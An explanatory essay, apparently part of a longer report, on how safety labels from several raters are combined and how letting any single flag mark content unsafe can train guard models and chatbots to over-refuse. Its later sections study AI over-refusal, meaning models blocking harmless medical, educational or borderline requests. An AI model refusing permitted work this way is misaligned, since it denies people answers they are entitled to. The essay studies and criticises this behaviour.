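Reasons are useful only where raters give them, and in DIVE only 16.8% of ratings have comments. A third of the 637 raters wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each. (Rastogi and colleagues reported 8.4% in 2024, but may have confused the percentage with the average number of comments per rater, which is also 8.4.) An analysis of comments therefore represents frequent commenters best. A project could require a reason for every lone flag, but that would discourage people who dislike writing from flagging.

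People also often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may make up a plausible reason afterwards, according to psychological research cited by Oesterling and colleagues. When asked about a flag, a rater who clicked the wrong button might defend it, while a rater whose instinct was sound might give a bad reason for it.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

Statisticians have a standard method for combining raters of unknown quality without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene set it out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Applied to safety labels, it gives each rater *i* a detection rate *s*ᵢ and a false-flag rate *f*ᵢ, and works in a loop:

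1. Start with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's flags with those labels to estimate *s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ and the share π of items that are unsafe.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

In the third step, the odds that an item is unsafe are π/(1 − π) multiplied by *s*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ for every rater who flagged it and by (1 − *s*ᵢ)/(1 − *f*ᵢ) for every rater who did not.

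This method limits the effect of careless raters, who can make an any-flag label unreliable. Someone who flags everything flags all unsafe items (*s* = 1) and all safe ones (*f* = 1), so their flag multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 1. The method can also label an item unsafe on a single flag, if the rater who flagged it rarely flags safe items and the others often miss unsafe ones.

The method fails when a minority of raters has a consistent view of its own. Suppose four raters each flag 90% of the answers the method currently treats as unsafe and 2% of the rest. The fifth flags 95% of the unsafe answers. She also flags every answer that recommends a home remedy, and these make up a quarter of the answers the method treats as safe, so her estimated false-flag rate is 25%. If 20% of answers are unsafe, the method gives an answer that only she flags about a 1 in 10,000 chance of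 being unsafe.

The method assumes that every item has one true label and that a rater's mistakes have no pattern beyond an overall rate. It therefore discounts the fifth rater's lone flags as heavily as those of someone who reached the same 25% rate by flagging safe answers at random. The more consistently she applies her standard, the more "errors" the method counts against her. If home remedies really are dangerous, it assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

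It also needs plenty of data, because estimating two rates for a person requires many judgements by that person on items that others have judged too. In the EquityMedQA study, each member of the public made three judgements. The experts who judged the skin-thickness answer did so as part of a set of nine questions.

### Inferring each rater's rules

The fifth rater's flags look random only to a method that ignores what the items are about. The annotator policy models that Oesterling and colleagues developed take the content into account. Software first records which of a fixed list of features each conversation contains, such as a false claim presented as fact, or a chatbot that asks a follow-up question. An algorithm then searches for combinations of features that predict one rater's flags. The result is a short list of rules for that rater, and a conversation that matches any of them counts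 as one the rater would flag. (This "any" combines one person's rules and not several people's flags.)

In one test, researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, then had both label the same material. Models fitted to the two sets of labels recovered the difference between the instructions.

They then fitted models to the DICES-350 raters and compared each one with a model of the expert labels. Some raters flagged conversations in which the user was abusive and the chatbot's reply was harmless, although their task was to judge the reply. Some flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

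Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a misunderstanding of the task and the other two gaps in the policy. Where the rules differ between demographic groups, they see a difference in values. The remedy for a misunderstanding is better instructions, the remedy for a gap is another line in the policy, and a difference in values requires a decision about how to accommodate different views.

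These diagnoses are the researchers' interpretation, and the rules alone don't establish them. A rater who thinks a chatbot should never be polite to an abusive user would produce the same flags as one who misread the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why. They used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from people who weren't reading carefully.

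In one of their examples, raters with a college education judged the tea answer unsafe, and those with no more than a high-school education judged it safe. The rule that separates the two groups combines false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user who is discussing a possible action and a chatbot that refuses to comply. The rule doesn't mention medicine, and suggesting tea is hardly a refusal, so a rule can match a group's flags without reflecting why the group raised them.

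Individual raters can also be hard to predict. For HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 raters. On posts where raters disagreed, its averaged predictions matched the majority label 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Averaging can remove minority views, so this comparison isn't a fair test of whether the separate outputs had captured them.

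The published accuracy figures for the policy models come from tests on language models acting as raters, and these may be more regular than people. On one part of BeaverTails, the lists of rules matched 71% to 83% of the verdicts from five such raters. In some cases most of the matches were "safe" verdicts, and the rules reproduced only 47% to 78% of the flags. If no rule accounts for a lone flag, the rater may have made a mistake, or the flag may be one of the many that the policy model fails to reproduce.

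## Whose judgement the any-flag rule favours

Even if a lone flag is sincere and the rater understood the task, the developer has to decide how much one person's objection should count when the other raters have none. The any-flag rule always lets that objection decide the label, which favours whichever rater on the panel flags most readily.

If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the any-flag rule gives an item the highest of its raters' scores, while the majority rule, with an odd number of raters, gives it the median. Under the any-flag rule, once one rater has flagged an item, further flags don't change its label.

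Suppose the five raters agree about how harmful the tea answer is, on a scale from 0 to 10, but start flagging at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The any-flag rule labels the answer unsafe if its harm is at least 2, and the majority rule does so if it is at least 4, the middle threshold. If the strictest rater lowered her threshold to 1, the any-flag rule's threshold would also fall to 1, but the other four could raise theirs to 10 without changing it.

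### What a flag leaves out

Now suppose that all five raters flag at 3 or more but disagree about how harmful each item is.

| Item | Scores | Total | Highest | Flags | Any-flag rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| B | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 17 | 9 | 1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 12 | 4 | 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Item B is the worst of the three by both total and highest score, and its average, 3.4, is above the level at which raters flag. But four raters scored it just below that level, so the majority rule labels only C unsafe. The any-flag rule catches B, but it also catches A, which received the lowest score that counts as a flag from one rater and zero from the others.

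The any-flag rule does not distinguish A from B, because a flag doesn't record severity. The rule takes the maximum of the flags, which is much cruder than the maximum of the scores. Someone who wants to protect whoever an item harms most would rank B first, then C, then A. Ranking by number of flags puts C first, with A and B tied. This comparison assumes that every rater means the same thing by a 9, which is doubtful. Flags have the same problem, since raters may also differ about what deserves a 3.

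The instructions to raters therefore matter as much as the rule. If the guidelines told raters to flag only at 5 or above, only B would receive a flag. The any-flag rule would label B unsafe and pass the other two, while the majority rule would pass all three. The any-flag rule protects individuals from serious harm when the bar for flagging is high, but it lets anyone with a slight misgiving veto content when the bar is low.

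### The affected, the offended and the alarmed

An answer may harm one person, offend another and alarm a third. Suppose again that the tea contains liquorice. The person most affected is a user with high blood pressure who drinks it. The person most offended may be a doctor who despises home remedies and would never drink the tea, and the most readily alarmed may be a rater who flags every answer about health as a precaution. These groups can overlap. A Black rater who flagged the lynching-tree reply in DICES may have found it offensive and also belong to the group that such replies harm.

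The any-flag rule guarantees influence only to the rater who is most easily alarmed. It protects the most affected people only if they are on the panel and flag more than other raters do. Suppose the liquorice tea would endanger 5% of the rater pool, and 60% of those people know this and flag the answer. Another 10% of the pool flags every answer about health, and nobody else flags this one. With a random panel of five, the rule labels the answer unsafe 50% of the time. It would do so 41% of the time even if the tea were harmless, so most of the unsafe labels don't depend on the danger.

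Affected people may also flag less than others. Some don't know about the risk, and some may have heard an insult so often that they no longer react to it. Others will never be on the panel, such as children, or a stranger whose face appears in a generated image. Balancing a panel by demographic group doesn't guarantee that it represents affected people's views, because raters from the same group often disagree. Raters can also flag on other people's behalf, as some of the White women who rated for DIVE did, so the any-flag rule protects people who aren't on the panel if a rater thinks of them.

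### Priority to the worst off

The best-known argument for putting the worst off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. He reached his principles by imagining people who choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, each person has to care about everyone because they could turn out to be anyone.

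A developer could choose an aggregation rule in the same way, without knowing whether they will be the person an answer harms or the person who needs it. For item B, a cautious developer would think first of the person behind the 9 and prefer the any-flag rule to the majority rule.

With other requests, someone could die whether the chatbot answers or refuses. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, and the same answer could help someone who is planning an overdose. Giving priority to the worst off requires comparing the worst outcome of answering with the worst outcome of refusing, but the any-flag rule counts only objections to answering.

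Rawls was concerned with the general framework of a society, and his least advantaged are people with poor prospects in life. A rater who is upset by one joke may be well off. The argument is better suited to an entire filter, which affects millions of conversations, than to a single label. But applying it to a filter requires finding out whom the filter leaves worst off, and raters' flags do not provide that information.

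### Comparing complaints one by one

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism seems closer to the any-flag rule, because it centres on individual objections. On his view, an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf and cannot combine their objections, so many small complaints never outweigh one person's much larger complaint. Scanlon's example is a choice between leaving someone to suffer electric shocks and interrupting a sports broadcast that millions are enjoying. However many viewers there are, none has as serious a complaint as the person being shocked.

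This is a good reason to be unhappy with how the majority rule treats item B. The rule lets four raters who see only slight harm outvote a fifth who has a serious complaint, even though their number doesn't make that complaint any less serious. Scanlon's reasoning also supports the label "unsafe" if refusing the request would be only a minor nuisance to each person who makes it, however many people that is.

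But Scanlon's method requires comparing how strong complaints are, and flags don't record their strength. The any-flag rule would interrupt the broadcast if someone was getting an electric shock, but also if a viewer disliked the commentator. Scanlon also expects reasonable people to withdraw an objection when they learn that someone else has a stronger one. Raters who work alone never hear from the person who needs the answer, so nothing prompts them to withdraw their objections.

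A flag is also an actual objection, whereas Scanlon asks what people *could reasonably* reject. An act can be wrong even if nobody complains, and a complaint can be unreasonable. The any-flag rule makes every complaint from the panel decisive and leaves out any objection the raters don't raise. A developer who wanted to follow Scanlon would have to read the flags and judge the reasons behind them.

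The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to Scanlon's ban on adding up complaints. In one of his cases, Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. Most people would treat Blue first, as Scanlon's view implies. Parfit then supposes that everyone faces 100 days, and that we can spare either Blue all 100 days or everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Blue still has the largest individual complaint, but Parfit thinks it clearly wrong to give her all the relief when the others are just as badly off. He thinks the answer in the first case depends on how badly off Blue would be, and that the number of people helped matters when everyone is equally badly off.

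The disagreement affects how a developer should think about refusals. If refusing a medical question slightly harms each of a million users, Scanlon's view allows one grave harm to outweigh all of those small harms, while Parfit's objection implies that the small harms together could outweigh the grave one. If some of those users are as ill as the person the answer would harm, even Scanlon's comparison no longer clearly favours refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Scanlon's followers can either accept such conclusions or look for ways to let the number of people affected decide between equally serious claims.

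### What the people harmed may know

Some arguments for the any-flag rule depend on what raters know rather than on fairness. For example, the rater with high blood pressure recognises the danger of the liquorice tea, but a majority vote would discard that warning.

This argument, though, supports giving certain raters more weight on certain subjects, whereas the any-flag rule lets any rater veto any answer. The rater who knows about liquorice can also veto an answer about tax law, and the rater who flags all medical answers has the same power.

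Special knowledge can also show that an item is harmless. A pharmacist may recognise that a particular tea contains no liquorice, or a member of an ethnic group may know that an ugly-sounding word is an ordinary term within it. Under the any-flag rule, that knowledge has no effect once another rater has flagged the item. The best argument for the rule is that a developer often can't predict which rater will know something useful, so it is safer to let every warning through. This works where someone then checks the warnings, as happened with EquityMedQA. If a lone flag goes straight into the training data, nobody finds out whether the rater had relevant knowledge.

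### Mill and Feinberg on harm and offence

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic case against letting objections decide what people may say. Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* interprets harm narrowly, as a direct violation of someone's rights. In Mill's example, a writer may claim in print that corn dealers starve the poor, even if this ruins a dealer's business, but no one may say it to an angry mob outside the dealer's house.

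A flag may reflect only a rater's discomfort. The guidelines of AEGIS2.0, for example, told raters to notice their own discomfort, but Mill would not have accepted discomfort as a reason for suppressing anything. He also wrote that if all of mankind but one agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. The any-flag rule gives a rater who disagrees with all the others roughly the power that Mill denied to that one person.

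The same passage also counts against the majority rule. Mill thought that neither one person nor nearly everyone may suppress an opinion because they object to it, so he gives a developer no reason to treat three objections as better grounds for suppression than one. A prescriptive policy that forbids only serious harms is more compatible with his view. Under such a policy, raters report whether they have found a serious harm, and the any-flag rule is a cautious way to use their reports as evidence.

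According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a real harm is not enough to justify a ban, because a society also has to consider how many people are harmed, how good the evidence is and whether a ban would cause worse problems. Alcohol contributes to a lot of violence, but few people conclude that it should be illegal. A rater's flag doesn't show how many people the content harms, how good the evidence of harm is or what problems a ban would cause.

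Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, allowed more restrictions than Mill. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1988) defended an "offence principle", under which preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though not necessarily a sufficient one. He weighed the seriousness of the offence, including how intense and widespread it is, against the reasonableness of the conduct. An offence counts for less if people can easily avoid it or have chosen to expose themselves to it.

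The case for prohibiting most chatbot answers is weak under this test. Only the person who asked sees the answer, and that person can close the window. One flag shows that somebody objected, but not how intense or common the reaction is. An offensive image that a user generates and posts publicly is different, because other people may come across it without choosing to.

Some raters flag content for reasons other than harm or offence. A rater may believe that a chatbot should never discuss adultery because adultery is immoral. Feinberg, in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, contrasts the liberal position, which accepts only harm and offence to others as grounds for criminal prohibition, with "legal moralism", which rejects that limit. Under the any-flag rule, a single moralist flag is enough to label content unsafe, unless the guidelines rule out such flags.

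Defenders of the rule can reply that a test based on ordinary reactions neglects people who are not ordinary. *Offensive Conduct*, a study of when the law may regulate such conduct, criticises the legal idea of a "standard person" for this reason and argues for routinely considering the interests of groups with natural or socially constructed vulnerabilities. A panel of five may contain only one member of such a group, and the other four would usually outvote that person under a majority rule. This is a fair criticism of majority voting, but it supports the any-flag rule only to the extent that lone flaggers come from vulnerable groups.

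Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offence can increase it by encouraging people to become more easily offended. If that happens with AI filters, users who rarely see rude or provocative answers might react more strongly to those that remain, and future raters drawn from those users would flag more. The any-flag rule would amplify the change because the most sensitive rater determines each label. This is only a conjecture about AI, but a developer could test it by showing the same items to new raters every year.

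Mill and Feinberg were concerned largely with coercion, and a company that decides what its own product will say is not punishing a speaker. Filtering a chatbot's answers doesn't wrong the chatbot, because it has no opinion to suppress. Users who want to ask and read do have a claim, but they can often go elsewhere. Mill also feared social pressure, though, and going elsewhere gets harder if most people come to rely on a few chatbots with similar filters.

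### Hecklers and nosey neighbours

American lawyers speak of a "heckler's veto" when the government restricts speech because of how its opponents react or might react. The legal scholar Harry Kalven coined the phrase. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the main objection is that such restrictions reward opponents for threatening violence instead of arguing back. In *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a speaker whose appearance had led to a riot outside the hall. Two years later, in *Feiner v. New York*, it upheld the conviction of a man who kept addressing an increasingly hostile crowd after police had asked him three times to stop. The law is therefore unsettled, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Hostile Audience Revisited* calls it "at best, murky".

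The comparison with raters is unfair in one respect. *The Heckler's Veto Today* defines the doctrine in terms of opponents who use or threaten violence. Raters do nothing wrong by objecting, since the developer pays them to judge the content.

The worry about incentives still applies if people can join a rater pool to remove content they oppose. Suppose campaigners make up 2% of a large pool and flag everything on one topic, while nobody else flags any of it. Under the any-flag rule, they would get 10% of items on that topic labelled unsafe with panels of five, and 88% with panels of 104. Under a majority rule with panels of five, they would need at least three campaigners on the same panel to get an item labelled unsafe, which would happen less than once in 10,000 panels. An any-flag rule is therefore a poor choice where developers recruit raters openly and the topics are politically contentious.

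Amartya Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, published in 1970, examined a conflict between individual liberty and respect for people's preferences. He thought that some choices belong to the individual, such as whether to sleep on one's back or one's belly, even if a nosey majority has views about it. His best-known illustration concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which one person at most will read. Econlib presents the two people involved as Mr Prude and Mr Lewd:

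| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man may decide about his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it", because Prude would rather not read it, and "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", because Lewd would rather read it. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so society should too. Each option then ranks below another, so there is no best choice.

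The any-flag rule avoids this circle because each item has only two possible labels and because the rule gives up the liberty that Sen wanted to protect. If Prude and Lewd are raters, Prude's flag keeps the book away from Lewd, and Lewd can't overrule it. That loss matters most for answers that affect only the person who asked. Instructions for making a bomb put other people at risk, so a rater who flags them isn't interfering in a private matter.

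A related problem can arise when the rule handles many items. Suppose a nurse mildly dislikes the tea answer but thinks explaining contraception is very important, while another rater mildly dislikes the contraception answer but thinks home remedies are very important. Each flags one answer, so the any-flag rule labels both unsafe, although both raters would prefer a chatbot that gives both answers to one that gives neither. Majority voting can go wrong in the same way, for instance when two of three raters mildly dislike each of three answers, but the any-flag rule needs only one mild objection per answer.

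### A veto on one side only

Under the any-flag rule, a rater who thinks an answer is dangerous can block it alone, but a rater who thinks refusing would be dangerous can get the answer allowed only if every other rater agrees. Under the majority rule, either label needs three of the five raters.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. The any-flag rule treats all raters alike but favours the unsafe label. That can be reasonable if missing a harm is much worse than blocking a harmless answer. For example, someone refused an answer about a medicine can often rephrase the question or ask a pharmacist, while someone who follows bad advice may suffer permanent damage.

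But the difference in seriousness varies from item to item, and the any-flag rule applies the same asymmetry to all of them. A refusal matters little to someone who wanted a rude limerick, but it may matter a great deal to a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets or to someone trying to recognise abuse by a partner.

Raters have no way to report that withholding a reply would harm someone, because the topics in the DICES questionnaire are all ways in which a reply might be bad. A rater who answers "No" throughout might consider the reply valuable or merely inoffensive, and the verdict is the same. Under the majority rule, such raters can at least outvote a flag. Under the any-flag rule, even a rater who would be harmed by a refusal and recognised the danger could not override another rater's flag.

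Those people may even belong to the groups the any-flag rule is supposed to protect. A Black student may want a frank explanation of what a lynching tree was, and a gay teenager may have questions about sex that he can't ask at home. A single rater who finds these subjects too sensitive can get the answers labelled unsafe. How often models then refuse is an empirical question, but the rule gives these users no way to object.

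If every rater could also veto the label "unsafe", any item the raters disagreed on would have no label, because each side would block the other's. So with only two labels, individual vetoes can protect at most one side.

### Moulin's proportional veto

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a way to let minorities block outcomes without giving any individual an unlimited veto. Under his proportional veto principle, x% of the voters should be able to block roughly x% of the outcomes. Kondratev and Ianovski, in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, contrast this with the majority principle, which gives all the power to 51% of voters and none to the other 49%.

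Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the formula. If there are *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *t* voters can veto

⌈*m* × *t*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A group blocks an option if its members can veto enough options to leave only ones that they all prefer to it. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives every group's veto. For five raters, the formula gives these results:

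| Number of options | Smallest group that can veto an option |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 raters |
| 3 to 5 | 2 raters |
| 6 or more | 1 rater |

Moulin's proportional veto principle doesn't support the any-flag rule, even though both aim to protect minorities. The principle gives a lone rater a veto only if there are more options than raters. With only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it is the same as majority rule. The any-flag rule lets one rater veto "safe", which is half of the possible outcomes and far more than that rater's proportional share.

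A third label makes compromise possible. Suppose three raters rank "safe" first, "needs caution" second and "unsafe" third, while the other two rank "needs caution" first, "unsafe" second and "safe" third. The two can veto "safe" and the three can veto "unsafe", so the item gets the label "needs caution". Ianovski and Kondratev begin with the same pattern of preferences in a society of 100 people, split 60 to 40. They see a good case for choosing the majority's favourite in an election, but point out that doing so would be unlikely to end an armed conflict. The compromise label shows that both sides had an objection, though it leaves open what the chatbot should do.

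Moulin's formula uses rankings, but flags only mark items as acceptable or unacceptable. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) developed a version for yes-or-no votes in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*. They call voters more flexible if they accept a larger share of the options. If a group makes up more than 1 − *s* of the voters and each member accepts at least a share *s* of the options, the best rule they found never selects an option that the whole group rejects.

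Suppose a chatbot drafts ten replies, five raters flag the ones they consider unsafe, and the developer wants to pick one. Raters who each flag two replies accept 80% of them, so a group of these raters needs more than 20% of the votes to block a reply they all flagged. Two of the five are enough. Raters who each flag seven replies need more than 70%, or four of the five, and a rater who flags everything gains no blocking power. Choosing the reply with the fewest flags instead guarantees protection only to groups larger than 1/(1 + *s*) of the voters, where *s* is the share of replies each member accepts. When each member flagged two replies, that is three of the five.

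This reverses the effect of the any-flag rule, which gives the most influence to whoever flags the most. It also gives raters a reason to save their flags for the replies they consider worst. But it requires several replies to choose from, so a developer who labels one reply at a time can't use it.

Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, extend the principle to choosing several options at once and discuss when a veto is appropriate. People at a buffet can ignore dishes they dislike, so it matters more that everyone finds something good. A playlist or a binding code of conduct affects everyone subject to it, so it matters more that no group has to put up with too much that it hates. A chatbot's answer about how to treat a cough is like a dish at a buffet, and other people's distaste for home remedies is a poor reason to remove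 it. Harassing images and bomb-making instructions affect people who never asked for them, and those people have a much stronger claim to a veto.

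## How any-flag labels can lead to over-refusal

Any-flag labels lead to refusals only when a developer trains a guard model or chatbot on them, and the trained model can make more or fewer errors than the labels contain. The number of harmless requests it refuses depends largely on whether the false alarms in the labels are concentrated in the same kinds of request.

### Ten thousand prompts

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 prompts, 500 of them harmful, and five independent raters judge each one. Every rater flags 70% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. The formulas for independent raters give these totals:

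| | Any-flag rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts labelled unsafe | 499 of 500 | 418 of 500 |
| Harmless prompts labelled unsafe | 2,149 of 9,500 | 11 of 9,500 |
| Share of unsafe labels that are correct | 19% | 97% |

The any-flag rule catches about 80 more harmful prompts and mislabels about 2,138 more harmless ones, or about 27 for each extra harmful prompt caught. The ratio is this high mainly because harmless prompts are 19 times as common as harmful ones.

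### What a model learns from the labels

A guard model learns to estimate how likely a prompt is to be labelled "unsafe", and blocks the prompt if the estimate exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.

If the false alarms are accidental and spread evenly across all harmless prompts, about 23% of each kind of harmless prompt will be labelled "unsafe". A model that learns this frequency correctly gives each harmless prompt a score of 23% and blocks none of them, despite the wrong labels.

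Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that the false flags fall only on touchy prompts, such as those about home remedies. These make up a fifth of the harmless prompts, and each rater flags them 25% of the time. The any-flag rule labels 76% of them unsafe, so a model that recognises touchy prompts gives each one a score of 76% and blocks them all.

| | Scattered false flags | False flags on touchy prompts |
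|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts the any-flag rule mislabels | 2,149 | 1,449 |
| Harmless prompts the resulting model blocks | 0 | 1,900 |
| Harmless prompts the majority rule mislabels | 11 | 197 |
| Harmless prompts the resulting model blocks | 0 | 0 |

With panels of five, a model trained on any-flag labels blocks a kind of prompt once about 13% of raters would flag it, because at that rate the chance that at least one of the five flags it is about 50% (1 − 0.87⁵). A model trained on majority labels blocks it only once half of raters would flag it. Any-flag labels can therefore lead to over-refusal of prompts that between 13% and 50% of raters would flag.

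Real models don't sort prompts into neat types or learn frequencies perfectly. They may memorise accidental errors, or apply what they learn about home remedies to all medical questions. Still, borderline prompts seem to be the first to be wrongly refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes an intervention that makes models refuse more harmful requests. The harmless prompts that the models began refusing were closer to a classifier's boundary than those they still answered, though closeness to the boundary did not explain every error.

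Scattered errors can affect chatbot training more than they affect a guard model. Developers often use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers during training, and the score has no threshold below which small probabilities are ignored. Suppose a helpful answer gets one point, an unsafe one loses *w* points and a refusal gets zero. If raters flag harmless answers at the same 5% rate, the any-flag rule labels 23% of them unsafe, and refusing scores higher than answering once *w* exceeds 3.4. With majority labels, *w* would have to exceed about 860. This assumes that the reward model reproduces the label frequencies and that raters never flag refusals.

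A product may also have both a guard model and a cautious chatbot. The user then gets an answer only if neither refuses, so their over-refusals add up unless they fall on the same requests.

### The evidence for a causal link

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model once on any-flag labels and once on majority labels and then compared refusals. The claim that any-flag labels cause over-refusal is therefore an inference from how training works, supported by experiments that changed the labels in other ways.

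In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) trained classifiers of sexist tweets on labels that partly match those the any-flag rule would give. They used about 5,700 tweets, each labelled by five raters, and trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, first on majority labels and then on "minority" labels, meaning the label fewer raters chose. If one or two raters call a tweet sexist, its minority label is "sexist", as under the any-flag rule. If three or four do, its minority label is "not sexist", whereas the any-flag rule would label it "sexist".

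| | Majority labels | Minority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test tweets with the label "sexist" | 31.5% | 34.3% |
| Test tweets BERT called sexist | 31.5% | 43.4% |
| Test tweets RoBERTa called sexist | 28.3% | 48.6% |

The labels differed by less than three percentage points, but the predictions differed by 12 and 20. A model would enlarge the difference in this way if it blocked a whole type of content because most examples of it were labelled "sexist". But the minority labels were inconsistent and may simply have confused the models. True any-flag labels would have been much stricter. All five raters agreed on 66% of the tweets, and if the same was true of the test set, roughly half of the test tweets had at least one flag.

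Some of the extra predictions may have been right. Pandya and colleagues examined a sample of 100 tweets on which raters disagreed and found that 69% of the disagreements reflected a defensible opinion rather than a mistake. Many were about compliments comparing women to delicate flowers, which some raters found kind and others sexist.

Any-flag labels from human raters are rare, but Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on them in *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*. Three volunteers from a pool of 42 labelled each of 21,000 tweets. Of these, 9,255 were labelled toxic by at least one volunteer, 4,424 by at least two, and only 1,490 by all three. Swearing accounts for much of the difference. The number of tweets labelled "obscene" rises from 2,403 to 6,652 when one volunteer is enough, and one of the disputed tweets is a coarse complaint about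 somebody's loud music. The researchers wanted a model that would recognise any post that made someone uncomfortable. They did not train a model on majority labels for comparison, so their results don't show how much stricter the any-flag model was.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models, including NVIDIA's Aegis Permissive and Aegis Defensive. The names match the two ways of counting a "Needs Caution" rating that Ghosh and colleagues describe, with "permissive" counting it as safe and "defensive" as unsafe. On material about finance, the permissive model caught 32% of the unsafe items and the defensive one caught 61%. If the models differ only in how they treat that rating, counting it as unsafe nearly doubled the share of unsafe items caught.

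The defensive model also had the higher F1 score on that material, 0.75 against 0.48. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the model's flags are correct, and how many of the harms it catches. But POLY-GUARD pairs unsafe examples with safe ones, and F1 on a balanced test says little about over-refusal in ordinary traffic. For the five raters above, F1 depends heavily on the mix of prompts:

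| Share of prompts that are harmful | F1 of any-flag labels | F1 of majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The two rules look almost equally good on the balanced set, although one of them mislabels 23% of the harmless prompts.

The closest experiment on chatbots is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of handling disagreement, none of which was the any-flag rule. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority did. How disagreement is handled can evidently change a chatbot's behaviour, but keeping every rating also supplies about three times as many training labels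 as using one label per answer, which may explain part of the gain. They measured toxicity but not refusals, and a model that refused everything would score very well on toxicity.

Some evidence suggests that models can pick up false alarms about a topic from their training labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers of TikTok comments about immigration, some trained on labels from language models and others on labels from people. The language models had flagged too many comments about border control. For classifiers trained on their labels, the topic's share of false alarms was four to five times its share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for the classifier trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments concerned border control, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Because there were so few, removing the topic also barely changed the overall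 score, and a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

Over-refusal has causes other than the aggregation rule. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to write down what the user was trying to achieve before judging the prompt. In several cases a model correctly described a harmless aim but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. Better labels might not have prevented these errors.

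The same researchers also changed the labels while keeping the prompts and training method fixed. Their annotators disagreed with the original labels on 27.5% of prompts, changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The guard model's average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811. This small rise is only weak evidence that labels matter little, because a model can become stricter or more lenient without much change in F1.

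### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench is a later and much larger set, built by having language models rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones. Kang and colleagues used a similar method to test guard models. They had a language model turn each example that broke a safety rule into one on the same topic that complied with it, and measured a guard model's false-positive rate as the share of these safe examples it flagged.

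Anyone building an over-refusal test has to decide which prompts are harmless, and so also needs a rule for combining raters' judgements. If the developers dropped every prompt that received even one flag, they would remove the borderline prompts on which any-flag labels cause the most over-refusal. A model trained on any-flag labels would then look less over-cautious than it is.

Scoring the responses is hard because many are neither a full answer nor a refusal. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of clear refusals but only 49% of partial ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* does not count a response as a refusal if it answers part of the request. Counting those responses as refusals would give a higher refusal rate.

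Most studies leave this scoring to software. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, WildGuard, a classifier that can detect refusals, agreed with human annotators on 88% to 95% of responses to XSTest, depending on which of the three annotators it was compared with. For a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", the range was 84% to 88%. Differences of a few percentage points between two models may therefore come from the scoring.

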